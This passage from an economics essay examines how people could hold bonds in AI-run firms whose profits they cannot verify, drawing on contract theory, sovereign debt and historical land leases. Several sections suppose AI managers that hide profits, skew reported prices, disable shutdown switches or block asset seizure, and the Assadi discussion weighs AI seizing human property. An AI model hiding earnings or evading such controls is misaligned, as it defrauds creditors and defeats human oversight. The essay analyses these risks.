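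If AI-run firms had borrowed heavily in ordinary money, their owners would benefit in the same way from a burst of inflation, even if the firms did nothing to cause it. But if AI systems also advised governments on monetary policy, bondholders would have reason to worry about advice that favoured debtors. This is speculation, and central banks might resist such advice, but bondholders could not detect the risk by reading a firm's accounts.

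### Bonds that follow prices

An indexed claim is a fixed claim whose payment rises and falls with a price index. Britain has sold indexed government bonds since 1981 and the United States since 1997.

An American indexed bond with a principal of 1,000 and an interest rate of 2% initially pays 20 a year. If the consumer price index rises by 3%, the principal becomes 1,030 and the annual interest becomes 20.60. After 30 years of 3% inflation, the principal is about 2,427 and the interest about 48.50, which buy what 1,000 and 20 bought at the start. If prices fall, the interest falls too, but at maturity the government repays at least the original 1,000. British indexed bonds have no such minimum.

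Investors accept a lower starting rate on indexed bonds than on ordinary bonds in exchange for protection against inflation. An indexed bond's market price still falls when real interest rates rise, but this doesn't reduce the payments to someone who holds it to maturity.

Indexation works less well when inflation is extreme, because statisticians need time to collect prices. American indexed bonds use index figures from about three months earlier. When inflation is 3% a year, the delay hardly matters, but if prices rose by 50% a month, a payment based on prices three months old would be worth only about 30% of what it should be.

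Governments issue most inflation-indexed bonds, but some British water and energy companies have issued them too. These companies can promise payments that follow inflation because their regulators have let their charges follow it. An AI-run firm whose own selling prices were falling might find such a promise much harder to keep.

### Which prices should the payment follow?

Prices in an economy run by AI might move in different directions. AI could make manufactured goods and many services much cheaper by replacing the labour that goes into them, but it could not make more land where people want to live. Energy might become more expensive if data centres and robots competed for it, though AI might find cheaper ways to produce it.

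Suppose that over 20 years land and energy prices triple while all other prices fall by 80%. A bondholder receives a fixed 100 a year and at first spends 40 on housing and energy and 60 on everything else. After 20 years, the same housing and energy cost 120 and everything else costs 12, for a total of 132.

| What the payment follows | Payment after 20 years | Compared with the 132 needed |
|---|---|---|
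| Nothing (an ordinary bond) | 100 | 32 short |
| Goods and services only | 20 | 112 short |
| An index with 20% weight on land and energy | 76 | 56 short |
| An index with 40% weight on land and energy | 132 | Exactly enough |
| Land and energy only | 300 | 168 over |

In this example, a bond tied to the wrong index is worse than an ordinary bond. The index with a 20% weight falls by 24%, so the payment falls to 76, which no longer covers even the holder's housing and energy.

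A central bank that kept average prices stable would not solve the problem. If land and energy made up 40% of the price index and other prices fell by 80%, land and energy prices would have to rise by 120% to keep the average unchanged. Someone who had spent 60% of their income on land and energy would then need 40% more money to buy the same things.

Improvements in quality can also reduce an indexed income. If a product gets better but costs the same, statisticians may count this as a fall in its price. Suppose a household spends 5% of its income on an AI service that becomes ten times as useful for the same monthly charge. A full quality adjustment would record a 90% fall in the service's price and lower the index by 4.5%. The household would be better off in one sense, but its indexed income would shrink while its bills stayed the same.

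People who rely on income from bonds to buy necessities might therefore prefer an index based mainly on housing, energy and food. But such an index could make default more likely, because a firm that sold cheap manufactured goods might not be able to afford payments that trebled along with the price of land. Firms that owned land or power stations would be better able to make these payments.

### Who would calculate the index?

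A price index should be easier to check than a firm's profits. It draws on prices from many sellers, one agency can calculate it for millions of bondholders, and people can compare it with their own bills. A single firm would also struggle to profit by distorting it. Suppose a firm owes a billion a year in indexed payments and supplies 1% of the goods in the index. It would have to cut its prices by 10% to lower the index by 0.1%, which would save it only a million a year.

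A government with large indexed debts has a much stronger incentive to understate inflation, and more power over the statistics. Argentina's government began to interfere with the national statistics institute in 2007. For several years, official inflation was around 10% or less while private estimates were mostly above 20%. A bond indexed to an official rate of 8% while prices really rose by 20% a year would lose about 41% of its real value in five years.

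Bondholders can lose from a change to the inflation index even when nobody cheats. Many British indexed bonds follow the Retail Prices Index, which statisticians have long considered flawed because it tends to overstate inflation. In 2020 the government announced that from 2030 the index would use the methods of another measure, which had usually risen by about one percentage point a year less, and it refused to compensate bondholders. A difference of one point a year would leave payments about 18% lower after 20 years. Some older bonds allowed holders to demand early repayment if a change to the index seriously harmed them, and bonds in AI-run firms could include a similar clause.

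Private firms can distort a narrow index more easily than a broad one. LIBOR, an interest rate benchmark that determined payments on trillions of dollars of contracts, relied on banks' own reports of what it would cost them to borrow. Traders at several banks persuaded colleagues to report false figures because the traders' profits depended on the rate, and regulators imposed large fines from 2012 onwards.

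An index in an AI-run economy could have the same weakness if most sellers were AI-run firms that reported their own prices. They could show every customer a different price, or lower the advertised price and add fees that the index left out. If many of these firms also owed indexed debts and used copies of the same model, they might all distort their prices in the same direction without explicit agreement. Statisticians could guard against this by using records of what people paid, particularly if the records came from buyers instead of the firms.

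Bondholders could do without an index by asking for payment in kind, as the monks of Bury did at Elveden. A firm might promise each holder a set amount of electricity every month, and the holder would need only a reliable meter to check it. But a holder who had to sell the electricity to pay rent or buy other things would be exposed to a fall in its price, as the colleges were when the price of corn fell.

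## What happens if an AI-run firm does not pay?

An index determines how much a firm owes but doesn't make it pay. Instead of watching the firm, a lender with a fixed claim relies on the threat of action after a default, such as the audit in models of costly state verification.

Goldstein points out in *Financial Contracting* that a lender who wants to avoid paying for an audit can also be bargained down. If a firm owes 80 and an audit costs 10, a manager with plenty of money could claim to be short and offer 70, and the lender would have no reason to refuse.

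If nobody can verify earnings at any price, lenders need a threat that works without an audit. Economists have studied two: refusing to lend again and seizing the firm's assets.

### Refusing to lend again

Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, analyse investors who commit to stop funding a firm if it performs poorly.

Suppose a firm needs a new loan of 20 each year. It earns 100 in 80% of years and nothing in the rest, and it will close after two years. Only the manager sees the earnings. The manager will repay nothing after the second year, because no further loan will follow. But after a good first year, the second loan is worth an average of 80 to the manager, so the manager will pay up to 80 to get it. The lender can make an average profit of up to 28 over the two years without seeing the accounts.

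The lender has to refuse the second loan after a bad first year, even though that loan of 20 would have produced 80 on average. Otherwise every manager would claim to have had a bad year. The threat of refusal also gives rivals a reason to make the firm fail, since one bad year can close it for good. Bolton and Scharfstein find that the best contract relaxes the threat somewhat to discourage such attacks, although this weakens the manager's incentives.

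More fundamentally, refusing to lend works only if the firm needs the lender's money. A manager who had hidden 100 from the first year could use it to fund the second, unless something prevented it. Refusing to lend would therefore work worst against the most profitable AI-run firms, and wouldn't work at all if other AI-run firms would lend to them.

### Seizing the assets

Hart and Moore's *Default and Renegotiation* (1998) assumes that a manager can steal the firm's cash but not its machines. The manager and the lender both know what the firm has earned but can't prove it to a court. If the manager defaults, the lender can seize the machines and sell them. The amount the lender gets for them is called their liquidation value.

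Suppose the firm has 100 in cash and owes 80. Its machines will earn another 150 next year if the manager keeps them, but they would sell for only 60. The manager defaults and makes a final offer of 60. The lender would get no more by seizing and selling the machines, so it accepts. It would still get only 60 if the debt were 200 instead of 80.

| Liquidation value | Debt | What the lender gets | What the manager keeps of the 100 |
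|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 100 |

A lender with more bargaining power could do better. If the lender made the final offer, it could demand all 100 in cash and a third of the machines, which would sell for 20. The manager would accept, because the remaining machines would earn 100, as much as the manager could get by walking away with the cash. If each side were equally likely to make the final offer, the lender would get 90 on average, so the manager would pay the 80 rather than negotiate.

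But a lender can make such a demand only if it knows how much cash the manager has. People who can't check an AI-run firm's accounts wouldn't know this, so they should probably expect no more than the liquidation value. They could still estimate that value without the accounts by counting the machines and looking up what similar ones sell for.

Carrying out the threat is wasteful when the firm really can't pay. Suppose it has only 30 in cash. The manager would promise part of next year's 150, but the lender couldn't enforce that promise because the machines will be worthless by then. So the lender takes the 30 and sells half the machines for another 30. Those machines would have earned 75, so the sale destroys 45 of value.

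These models are deliberately extreme. Bolton (2014), in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, points out that if earnings were unverifiable, firms financed entirely by shares should not exist, yet they are fairly common. AI-run firms might be closer to this extreme than today's firms, but nobody knows how close.

### One creditor or many?

Renegotiation is normal even among firms with honest accounts. Bolton cites a finding by Roberts and Sufi that borrowers and lenders renegotiate over 90% of long-term corporate debt before it matures. Renegotiation is harder when a firm has many lenders, and that difficulty can help the lenders.

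Goldstein uses a 1996 model by Bolton and Scharfstein to explain why two lenders can recover more than one. Suppose a firm is worth 100 to its manager and has two machines that are useless apart. A single lender who has seized both can expect to sell them back to the manager for 50, splitting the gain equally. If two lenders hold one machine each, the manager needs both to agree. The model then gives each of the three parties a third, so the lenders get about 67 between them.

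This makes deliberate default less tempting. But if the manager has no money, the lenders have to find an outside buyer, who would also get a smaller share of the gain and might not bother to bid. Bonds held by millions of people would therefore be better at deterring cheating than at recovering money from a firm that had really failed.

### What could creditors take from an AI-run firm?

Liquidation can mean replacing a firm's manager rather than selling the firm for parts. In an earlier model, from *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (Hart and Moore, 1991), the manager, instead of stealing, threatens to quit. The lender could respond by installing a new manager. The liquidation value is then what the firm would earn under the new manager, minus the new manager's pay.

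Replacement AI systems could make lending to AI-run firms much safer. If the machines in the example would earn 150 under a replacement that cost 10 to run, their liquidation value would be 140 instead of 60, and the current manager would pay the 80 in full. The replacement would help only if it were honest, and shareholders face the same difficulty when they threaten to dismiss an AI manager.

The law might help too. *A Theory of Liquidity and Risk Management* (Bolton, Wang and Yang, 2014) describes Hart and Moore's theory as starting from the fact that people can't legally sell themselves into slavery to raise money. A human manager can always leave, but a firm that owned its AI manager could pledge it to the lenders along with the machines.

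Such a pledge might be worth less than it sounds, because an AI system can be in several places at once. The main things creditors might try to take differ a great deal in how easily a manager could keep them out of reach:

| Asset | Could the manager keep it from creditors? | Value to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Land, buildings and power connections | Only by force or by locking people out | High if other firms need them |
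| Chips | By moving them abroad or disabling them | High at first, but falls quickly |
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) | By keeping a secret copy | Uncertain, especially if others have a copy |
| Contracts with customers | By steering customers to another firm | Low if customers can leave |
| Cash | By hiding or spending it | Full value, if found |

Lenders already accept chips as collateral. In 2023, the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips. But Hart and Moore's model implies that a loan has to shrink at least as fast as the value of the assets behind it. Suppose a firm borrows 100 to buy chips that would sell for 60 after one year, 35 after two, 15 after three and nothing after four. Ignoring interest, if the firm repays 25 a year, it will still owe 75 after the first year. The lender could get only 60 for the chips, so the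 manager could insist on reducing the debt to 60. To prevent this, the lender would have to ask for 40 in the first year, then 25, 20 and 15.

People who wanted to live off bonds for decades would therefore need more durable collateral, such as land or power stations. They could lend against chips for a few years at a time, but they would have to keep finding new borrowers.

Bondholders would also need to stop the firm from pledging the same assets to someone else. Bolton explains that a registered lien, which is a legal claim on a specific asset, is enforceable against later lenders. A covenant not to borrow more binds only the borrower and has no force against new lenders in bankruptcy. If AI-run firms started lending to each other, human bondholders without liens could have to share the assets with creditors who collected much faster.

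All this assumes that creditors can seize the assets. If the assets are worth 60 but trying to seize them costs 10 and works half the time, the threat is worth 20, and the manager doesn't need to offer more than that. An AI manager that controlled the locks, passwords and robots on a site could reduce its payments by making seizure difficult. Hart and Moore note that an investor has no leverage over a manager who can divert everything, including the assets.

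Creditors who succeeded would then have to decide what to do with the firm. Hart (2001) writes in *Financial Contracting* that creditors often acquire some of the powers of owners in bankruptcy. Unless they sold the firm, they would hold a residual claim on a business they could not check, which is what they had bought bonds to avoid. The bishops of Winchester could go back to farming when a lease failed, but few people could run an AI firm's machines.

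### Roman landlords and unpaid rents

Two Roman writers who owned distant estates reached different conclusions about fixed rents. In *On Agriculture*, written in the first century AD, Columella advises owners to let an estate they can't visit regularly to free tenants instead of leaving it to slave bailiffs. He recommends this especially for grain land, because he thinks a tenant can't damage it as badly as vines or trees.

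His reasons include neglect and false accounts. The slaves hire out the oxen, feed the animals badly and plough carelessly. They claim to have sown far more seed than they have, steal grain during threshing or let others steal it, and record the stored crop dishonestly.

Columella advises owners to insist more on good farming than on prompt payment, because a tenant who farms well will usually make a profit and won't dare to ask for a lower rent. But he also expects them to collect the rent, and repeats a moneylender's remark that even good debts go bad if the lender never calls them in.

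About fifty years later, Pliny the Younger couldn't collect all the rent his tenants owed. He told his friend Paulinus (*Letters* IX.37) that their arrears had grown over the previous five years despite large rent reductions. Many had given up hope of clearing their debts and no longer tried to reduce them. They were even consuming the crops, since they thought they would gain nothing by saving them. Pliny decided to charge a share of the produce instead of money, and to appoint some of his own people to supervise the work and guard the harvest. He admitted that this would take great honesty, sharp eyes and many hands.

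Pliny was exchanging a fixed claim for a residual one because his tenants were defaulting, and he accepted the extra checking this required. Another of his letters (III.19) suggests why he didn't seize the tenants' property instead. He was thinking of buying a neighbouring estate whose owner had repeatedly sold the goods that tenants had pledged as security. The sales reduced the arrears for a while, but they left the tenants without the means to farm, so the arrears grew again. Replacement tenants were also hard to find, and Pliny partly blamed this shortage for a fall in the estate's price from five million sesterces to three million.

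These are the opinions of two landowners, and nobody knows whether Pliny's new plan worked. Their views are compatible, since Columella complains about managers who cheat and Pliny about tenants who can't pay. Fixed rents can help prevent cheating, but they become unreliable when tenants are poor and hard to replace. Pliny could fall back on crop shares because his overseers could judge a harvest. If an AI-run firm stopped paying its bondholders, they might have nobody who could judge its output in the same way.

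### Debtors that no court can compel

Governments are the best modern example of borrowers whom creditors can't easily force to pay. A court can't close a country down and sell it, and the law protects most government property from seizure. Yet governments borrow heavily from foreigners and usually repay. An obvious explanation is that they want to borrow again.

Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1989 that this explanation is not enough. Suppose a country's income alternates between 120 in good years and 80 in bad ones. It borrows 20 in each bad year and repays 22 in the next good one, so it can spend 100 in bad years and 98 in good ones. If it defaults in a good year, no one will ever lend to it again, but it can deposit 20 in a foreign bank instead of repaying 22, and withdraw 22 in the next bad year.

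| | Income | Spending if it borrows and repays | Spending if it defaults and saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good year | 120 | 98 | 100 |
| Bad year | 80 | 100 | 102 |

The country is better off by 2 every year, forever. If bad years come unpredictably, it can buy insurance instead of making deposits. In *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff (1989) doubt that foreign institutions would refuse to insure a country that paid cash in advance. They cite historical studies which found that a country's repayment record had little effect on its ability to borrow. They conclude that countries repay mainly because lenders can threaten direct sanctions, such as interfering with trade.

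Kletzer and Wright's *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter* (2000) replies to Bulow and Rogoff, whose argument requires foreign banks and insurers to keep their promises to a country that has just defaulted. Kletzer and Wright show that lending can survive without sanctions if neither side can commit to pay, because a defaulter then can't count on getting its deposits back.

Later evidence also suggests that reputation matters more than Bulow and Rogoff thought. Cruces and Trebesch's *Sovereign Defaults* (2013) covers 180 debt restructurings between 1970 and 2010, in which creditors lost an average of about 37%. Countries that imposed larger losses tended to pay higher interest afterwards and to wait longer before they could borrow again. This may be partly because those countries were in worse shape.

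Creditors of governments that default seldom lose everything. *Sovereign Bonds since Waterloo* (Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch, 2022) finds that over two centuries governments rarely repudiated their debts outright, and that the median loss in a restructuring was below 50%. Foreign-currency government bonds still returned over 6% a year on average after inflation, because investors charged enough interest to cover the defaults. In 2024, Ghana and Ukraine restructured their debts and cut the face value of most of the affected international bonds by about 37%.

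Lending to a debtor that no court can force to pay can still be profitable if the lender can charge for the risk and spread it. But countries stay in one place and generally want to borrow abroad again. An AI-run firm might save its profits so that it doesn't need another loan, as in Bulow and Rogoff's argument, or move its business into a new firm with no record of default.

After Argentina defaulted in 2001, most of its creditors eventually accepted about 30 cents on the dollar, but the hedge fund NML Capital refused. In 2012, NML persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine naval ship, but Argentina recovered it within three months. An American court put much more pressure on Argentina by barring it from paying its other bondholders through the usual banks unless it also paid NML. Argentina defaulted again in 2014, and in 2016 a new government settled with NML for about $2.3 billion.

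Creditors could put similar pressure on an AI-run firm if it depended on banks, power companies or chipmakers that obeyed human courts. This might work even if nobody could seize the firm's own machines. It would work less well if AI systems came to run the banks and chipmakers too.

### Switching the machines off

Under Trammell and Ho's most extreme scheme, citizens could apply more direct pressure with a device that would shut down or even destroy the machines they own. Trammell and Ho compare this to a strike, in which workers stop production by withholding their labour. Citizens whose labour was no longer needed could withhold their machines instead.

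The citizens in this scheme are owners, but lenders could also use a device that switches off a firm's machines. Some American car lenders already install one that stops the engine from starting after a missed payment. It works without anyone knowing what the borrower earns, so it would be useful against a firm with unreadable accounts. But it would help shareholders as much as bondholders, because shareholders could switch the machines off until the firm paid a dividend.

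A threat to destroy the machines might not be credible, because the lender in the earlier example would lose the 60 they could have sold for. Hart and Moore leave physical punishment out of their model partly because an investor gains nothing by carrying out a costly punishment once the money has gone. A threat to shut the machines down temporarily is more credible. If each day of shutdown cost the manager 1 and the lender almost nothing, the lender could wait for payment.

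Trammell and Ho acknowledge that such devices could be immensely dangerous in critical infrastructure if implemented badly. A switch that one person could use would invite blackmail, while one that needed a million people to agree might never be used. The firm could also bribe or persuade holders not to act, and an AI manager might find a way to disable the device before defaulting. Holders would have to test the switches regularly, which is a form of checking, though probably easier than auditing the accounts.

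### Would AI systems protect human property?

These threats all depend on someone being able to act against the firm. *The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi of the AI company Mechanize, argues that AI systems might respect human claims for their own reasons. It proposes letting AI systems with persistent goals earn wages and own property. They would then be reluctant to take people's property, because doing so would make everyone's property less secure, including their own.

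Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize the roughly $1 trillion of wealth in Alaska. They could change the law and would easily win a war. His main answer is that people everywhere would fear being next and would stop working and investing.

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, similarly proposes letting AI systems make contracts, own property and bring lawsuits, so that they and humans could gain from trade. Assadi's proposal does not require AI systems to want human labour, so it could apply to people who live entirely off bonds or shares.

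In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, host Daniel Filan objects that property rights are useful because they encourage productive people to work and cooperate, so AI systems could agree to protect everyone who produces something and take the property of those who don't. Assadi replies that newer systems will eventually make each AI system obsolete too, so none of them should want such a rule. This reply is weaker if AI systems can upgrade themselves indefinitely, or if progress eventually stops. Assadi adds that even the most advanced systems might not take the property if weaker systems they employed would stop working in protest.

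Filan also points out that people kill pigs without worrying that more intelligent beings might one day do the same to humans. Assadi responds that humans, unlike animals, can understand an offer and keep an agreement, and that AI systems will know from the start that more capable ones are coming. He adds that Amazon doesn't rob people who sell ice cream on the beach, although it is a far more sophisticated organisation.

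A single breach could lead to others. Filan imagines many AI systems that each have a 0.5% chance of seizing some human property. If 100 of them act independently, there is about a 39% chance that at least one will do so, and the rest would then have less reason to hold back. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning, but suggests that AI systems might police one another.

He also accepts that his argument fails if one AI system becomes powerful enough not to need anyone else, or if AI systems can coordinate almost perfectly. He puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10% even if governments follow his advice, and at perhaps twice that if they don't.

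For bondholders, the most important objection may be that AI systems could take part of what people own without destroying confidence in property. Assadi agrees that partial expropriation has sometimes been economically rational. Default is a particularly mild form of it, because investors expect some defaults and keep lending afterwards. AI-run firms could impose losses of 40% on human bondholders every few decades, as governments have done, while otherwise respecting property. Assadi's argument therefore gives bondholders less reassurance about missed payments than about theft.

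An AI-run firm would have more reason to pay its bondholders if AI systems held the same bonds as people. A default would then also hurt AI investors, who might be better able to retaliate. Broner, Martin and Ventura's *Sovereign Risk and Secondary Markets* (2010) describes a similar protection for foreigners who lend to a government. If they can sell their bonds to the country's own citizens, whom the government wants to repay, the government has less to gain by defaulting. Human bondholders might likewise be safer if they could sell to AI investors at short notice.

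Assadi's proposal would let AI systems own property, so an AI manager with savings of 50 could pledge them to creditors and would then have something to lose. But the proposal would also let AI systems refuse work, so a firm could no longer pledge its manager as collateral. Lenders would again face the problem in Hart and Moore's model, where the manager can always threaten to quit.

### Many defaults at once

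The liquidation value of a firm's assets depends on who can buy them. If one AI-run firm fails, others will probably want its chips. If hundreds fail together, perhaps because they all run on the same model or because the price of AI services has collapsed, the most likely buyers will be short of money too.

Suppose this reduces the liquidation value in the earlier example from 60 to 20. A firm with 100 in cash and a debt of 80 can now offer 20 instead of 60, even though its own earnings have not changed. A wave of unavoidable defaults could therefore lead healthy firms to default deliberately.

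Governments may also side with debtors when many of them are in trouble. Before 1933, many American bonds had a gold clause, which let the holder demand payment in gold or its equivalent and so worked much like indexation. Congress cancelled these clauses during the Depression, before the United States devalued the dollar. The devaluation would otherwise have raised what these debtors owed by 69%. The Supreme Court largely upheld the cancellation in 1935. A government that got most of its tax revenue from AI-run firms might be similarly reluctant to let bondholders close them down.

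## How much growth would humans give up, and who would get it?

Bondholders give up any share in an AI-run firm's growth, even if the firm always pays them and the money keeps its value. How much they give up depends on how fast AI makes the economy grow, what happens to interest rates, and how much of the profit would have reached shareholders.

### Shares and bonds since 1900

Over the long run, shareholders have done far better than bondholders. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026), in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, calculate that American shares returned 6.6% a year after inflation from 1900 to 2025, compared with 1.6% for long-term bonds and 0.5% for Treasury bills, which are short-term government debt. With income reinvested, $1 grew in real terms to $3,296 in shares and $7.50 in bonds. Shares also did best in all 21 countries with continuous records.

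Even if dishonest managers had taken a further three-quarters of the shareholders' real return every year, the shareholders would still have earned as much as the bondholders.

But human managers ran all these firms, so nobody can infer from their record how much AI managers would take. Unexpected inflation also caused part of the gap, and inflation-indexed bonds would have avoided that loss. And the United States was an unusually good place to invest. Investment Officer notes that the data include permanent losses, such as those in Russia. The 1917 revolution there wiped out both shareholders and bondholders.

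Growth also does not always reach existing shareholders. Since 1900, shares in emerging markets have returned 6.9% a year in dollars, against 8.5% in developed markets, even though investors often expect faster growth to bring higher returns. Emerging markets have done better since 1960. About 80% of the value of American listed firms in 1900 was in industries that are now small or extinct, and much of the later growth came from firms that investors could not yet buy. People who own shares in today's AI companies could likewise miss growth that comes from firms they cannot yet buy.

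### Why faster growth should raise interest rates

Bondholders might get some of the growth through higher interest rates. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, show that this happens in a wide range of standard models. In the simplest of them, the real interest rate is

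r = ρ + θg

where ρ is impatience, g is the growth rate, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1% and a coefficient of 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%. If growth rises to 10%, the rate rises to 11%.

A rise in interest rates hurts anyone who already owns a long-term bond. An indexed zero-coupon bond, for example, makes a single inflation-adjusted payment when it matures. If it pays 100 in 30 years, it is worth about 41 today at an interest rate of 3%. At 11% it is worth about 4, a loss of 89%.

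| Time until the bond pays | Loss if the real rate rises from 3% to 11% |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 7% |
| 5 years | 31% |
| 10 years | 53% |
| 30 years | 89% |

Someone who keeps the 30-year bond until it matures loses only the chance to lend the same money at 11%.

People who buy new bonds after the rise do much better. If the economy grows by 10% a year for 30 years, it becomes about 17 times as large. Money reinvested at 3% grows only 2.4 times, so its share of the economy falls to 14% of what it was. Money reinvested at 11% grows nearly 23 times, so its share rises by about 31%. Someone who had held one-year bonds would lose a little at first and could then lend at the new rate.

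This works only for lenders who reinvest nearly everything. If they earned 11% on their capital and spent 3% of it each year, their wealth would grow about tenfold in 30 years, but their share of the economy would still shrink.

Existing shares would probably do better than existing long-term bonds, although their prices might not rise. If dividends grow with the economy, a share is worth next year's dividend divided by r − g, the interest rate minus the growth rate. In this example, r − g stays at 1% when growth speeds up, so the price does not change. With a coefficient of 2, the interest rate would rise from 5% to 21%, r − g would rise from 3% to 11%, and the price would fall by 73%. Chow and his co-authors therefore consider AI's effect on share prices ambiguous.

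If interest rates rise as the simple rule predicts, new bonds and shares would earn the same return in a world without risk. Humans could then keep up with the economy by lending to AI-run firms for short periods, without knowing anything about the firms' profits. That would remove much of the case for shares.

Chow and colleagues find that high yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to precede faster growth. They find a similar relationship using inflation forecasts from 89 countries. These data cover ordinary growth, whereas Chow and colleagues define transformative AI as raising growth above 30% a year. They also point out that a serious risk of extinction would raise interest rates, because people would see less point in saving.

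Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has shown how AI could do the reverse. In his results, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra average return on shares, rises from 6% to over 20%.

If safe bonds paid nothing while the economy grew by 11% a year, a bondholder's share of the economy would fall to about 4% of its starting level in 30 years. Newly issued bonds would do no better than old ones. If stocks returned 20% a year, a stockholder's share of the economy would grow about tenfold over the same period, although a premium that large is a reward for considerable risk.

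An earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), found that expectations of AI could push interest rates up well before any breakthrough. Blockworks puts that forecast at 16% and quotes a remark that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

### What bond markets have done so far

Bond yields have tended to fall when AI companies release new models. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi studied American government bonds around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a model. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

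To check whether the fall was due to chance, they compared the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years, then corrected for having tested many kinds of bond. The fall was statistically significant over 15 trading days on either side of a release (p = 0.039), but not over 30 (p = 0.132).

They also used the forecasting site Metaculus to separate good news about AI progress from bad. Forecasters moved their median date for general AI closer around the time of 17 releases, and yields fell clearly. They moved it further away around the time of the other 13, and yields did not change significantly. Yields still fell around the 17 releases when the researchers dropped any two or three dates, though the result sometimes lost statistical significance.

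Investors therefore seem to take AI seriously, but what they expect is much less clear. In a simple model where one typical consumer sets all prices, lower yields mean that investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme event such as extinction. Each release would have lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, and all 30 releases together by nearly 1.5 points. Andrews and Farboodi find these effects surprisingly large and look for other explanations.

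In Maresca's account, AI may shift wealth towards shareholders, while people who hold safe bonds expect to consume less and want to save more. Ricardo Caballero suggests instead that AI makes the wealthy richer and that they save much of the gain, which pushes interest rates down. In either case, bondholders could earn little even while the economy grew quickly.

A third explanation applies only to governments. Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that growth makes American government debt safer, because tax revenue rises quickly with national income while most spending does not. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion, and that yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points if markets fully priced this in.

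Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the cost of insuring against an American default, which counts somewhat against this idea. But if the idea is right, the fall in Treasury yields is a poor guide to what AI-run firms would pay, because a firm can't tax the whole economy as a government can.

Why yields fell matters more to bondholders than how far they fell. If yields fell because investors expect less growth, bondholders give up less by not owning shares. If they fell because investors expect the gains to go to shareholders, people who hold only bonds could miss most of those gains.

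### How much dishonesty can growth make up for?

If true profit is E, an outside shareholder who owns a fraction s gets s(1 − h)E, where h is again the hidden share. This is more than a fixed payment F as long as

h < 1 − F/(sE)

If F is 50, s is one half and E is 1,000, the manager could hide up to 90% of the profit before the shareholder would have been better off with the fixed payment.

| True profit | Break-even hidden share | Years to grow from 50 at 2% a year | Years to grow from 50 at 10% a year |
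|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 35 | 7 |
| 200 | 50% | 70 | 15 |
| 500 | 80% | 116 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 151 | 31 |
| 5,000 | 98% | 233 | 48 |

A shareholder facing a very dishonest manager would need more than a lifetime to catch up at 2% growth, but might catch up within a few decades at 10%.

But the hidden share of profit may rise. A larger and more complex firm might be harder to check, and its manager might get better at hiding profit. If profit grows by 10% a year while the fraction the manager reports shrinks by about 9% a year, reported profit hardly changes. After 30 years the manager is hiding 94% of profit, and the shareholder has received none of the growth. In the basic theory, a manager who faces neither an audit nor dismissal hides all the profit, so the shareholder gets nothing however much the firm grows.

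The formula also compares payments without considering what investors paid for them. If buyers expect a manager to hide 60% of the profit forever, they should pay only 40% as much for the shares. They then earn a normal return, and lose only if the manager hides more than they expected. This protects buyers whose guesses are right on average. But people trading against AI systems that understood the firms better might mostly buy shares whose managers hid more than the price allowed for.

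The formula also treats the fixed payment as permanent. If someone can reinvest in new bonds at 11%, the manager must be more honest for shares to be the better choice.

### Irish middlemen

Irish landlords in the eighteenth century show how much a long fixed claim can cost its owner. Many let their land to middlemen, whom Ask About Ireland describes as tenants on long leases who sublet for shorter periods at higher rents. The middleman, rather than the landlord, dealt with dozens of small farmers, worked out what each could afford, and kept the difference between the two rents.

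A typical lease ran for the lives of three named people together with a fixed number of years. According to *Subdivision and Subletting of Holdings*, these leases lasted up to half a century or more on average, and one landowner called such a lease "eternity in parchment". The population grew rapidly and farm prices were high in the years before 1815, so demand for land rose sharply, but landlords could not raise the rent until the lease ended.

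A fixed-payment contract that seems reasonable in a slowly growing economy can give away almost everything in a fast-growing one. Suppose a lease fixes the rent at 100 a year for 50 years, and the land's market rent starts at 100. If the market rent rises by 2% a year, the middleman keeps about 41% of all the rent over the lease. If it rises by 10% a year, the middleman keeps about 96%.

Landowners resented this. Durrus History's *Catholic middlemen on the Kenmare and Lansdowne estates 1755 and 1775* (2015) quotes a complaint in the Kenmare estate records that middlemen screwed "enormous rents from some beggarly dairyman" and then spent their time in the alehouse. The complaint came from the landlord's side, so it is hardly neutral, but it suggests that middlemen's income came more from holding old leases than from running the land well.

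Irish landlords at least had a reversion once the lease finally ended.

### The Permanent Settlement of Bengal

In 1793 the British East India Company fixed the land tax in Bengal forever, and so gave up any share of later growth in rents. The landholders who owed the tax, known as zamindars, could keep whatever else they collected.

The Company had spent more than two decades trying to find out how much revenue the land could yield. In *The Permanent Settlement and the Emergence of a British State*, Roy (2023) argues that this lack of information helps explain both the delay and the final agreement. Officials suspected the zamindars of hiding how much their estates could yield, and local officers of helping them. Sending investigators into the districts produced corruption and misinformation.

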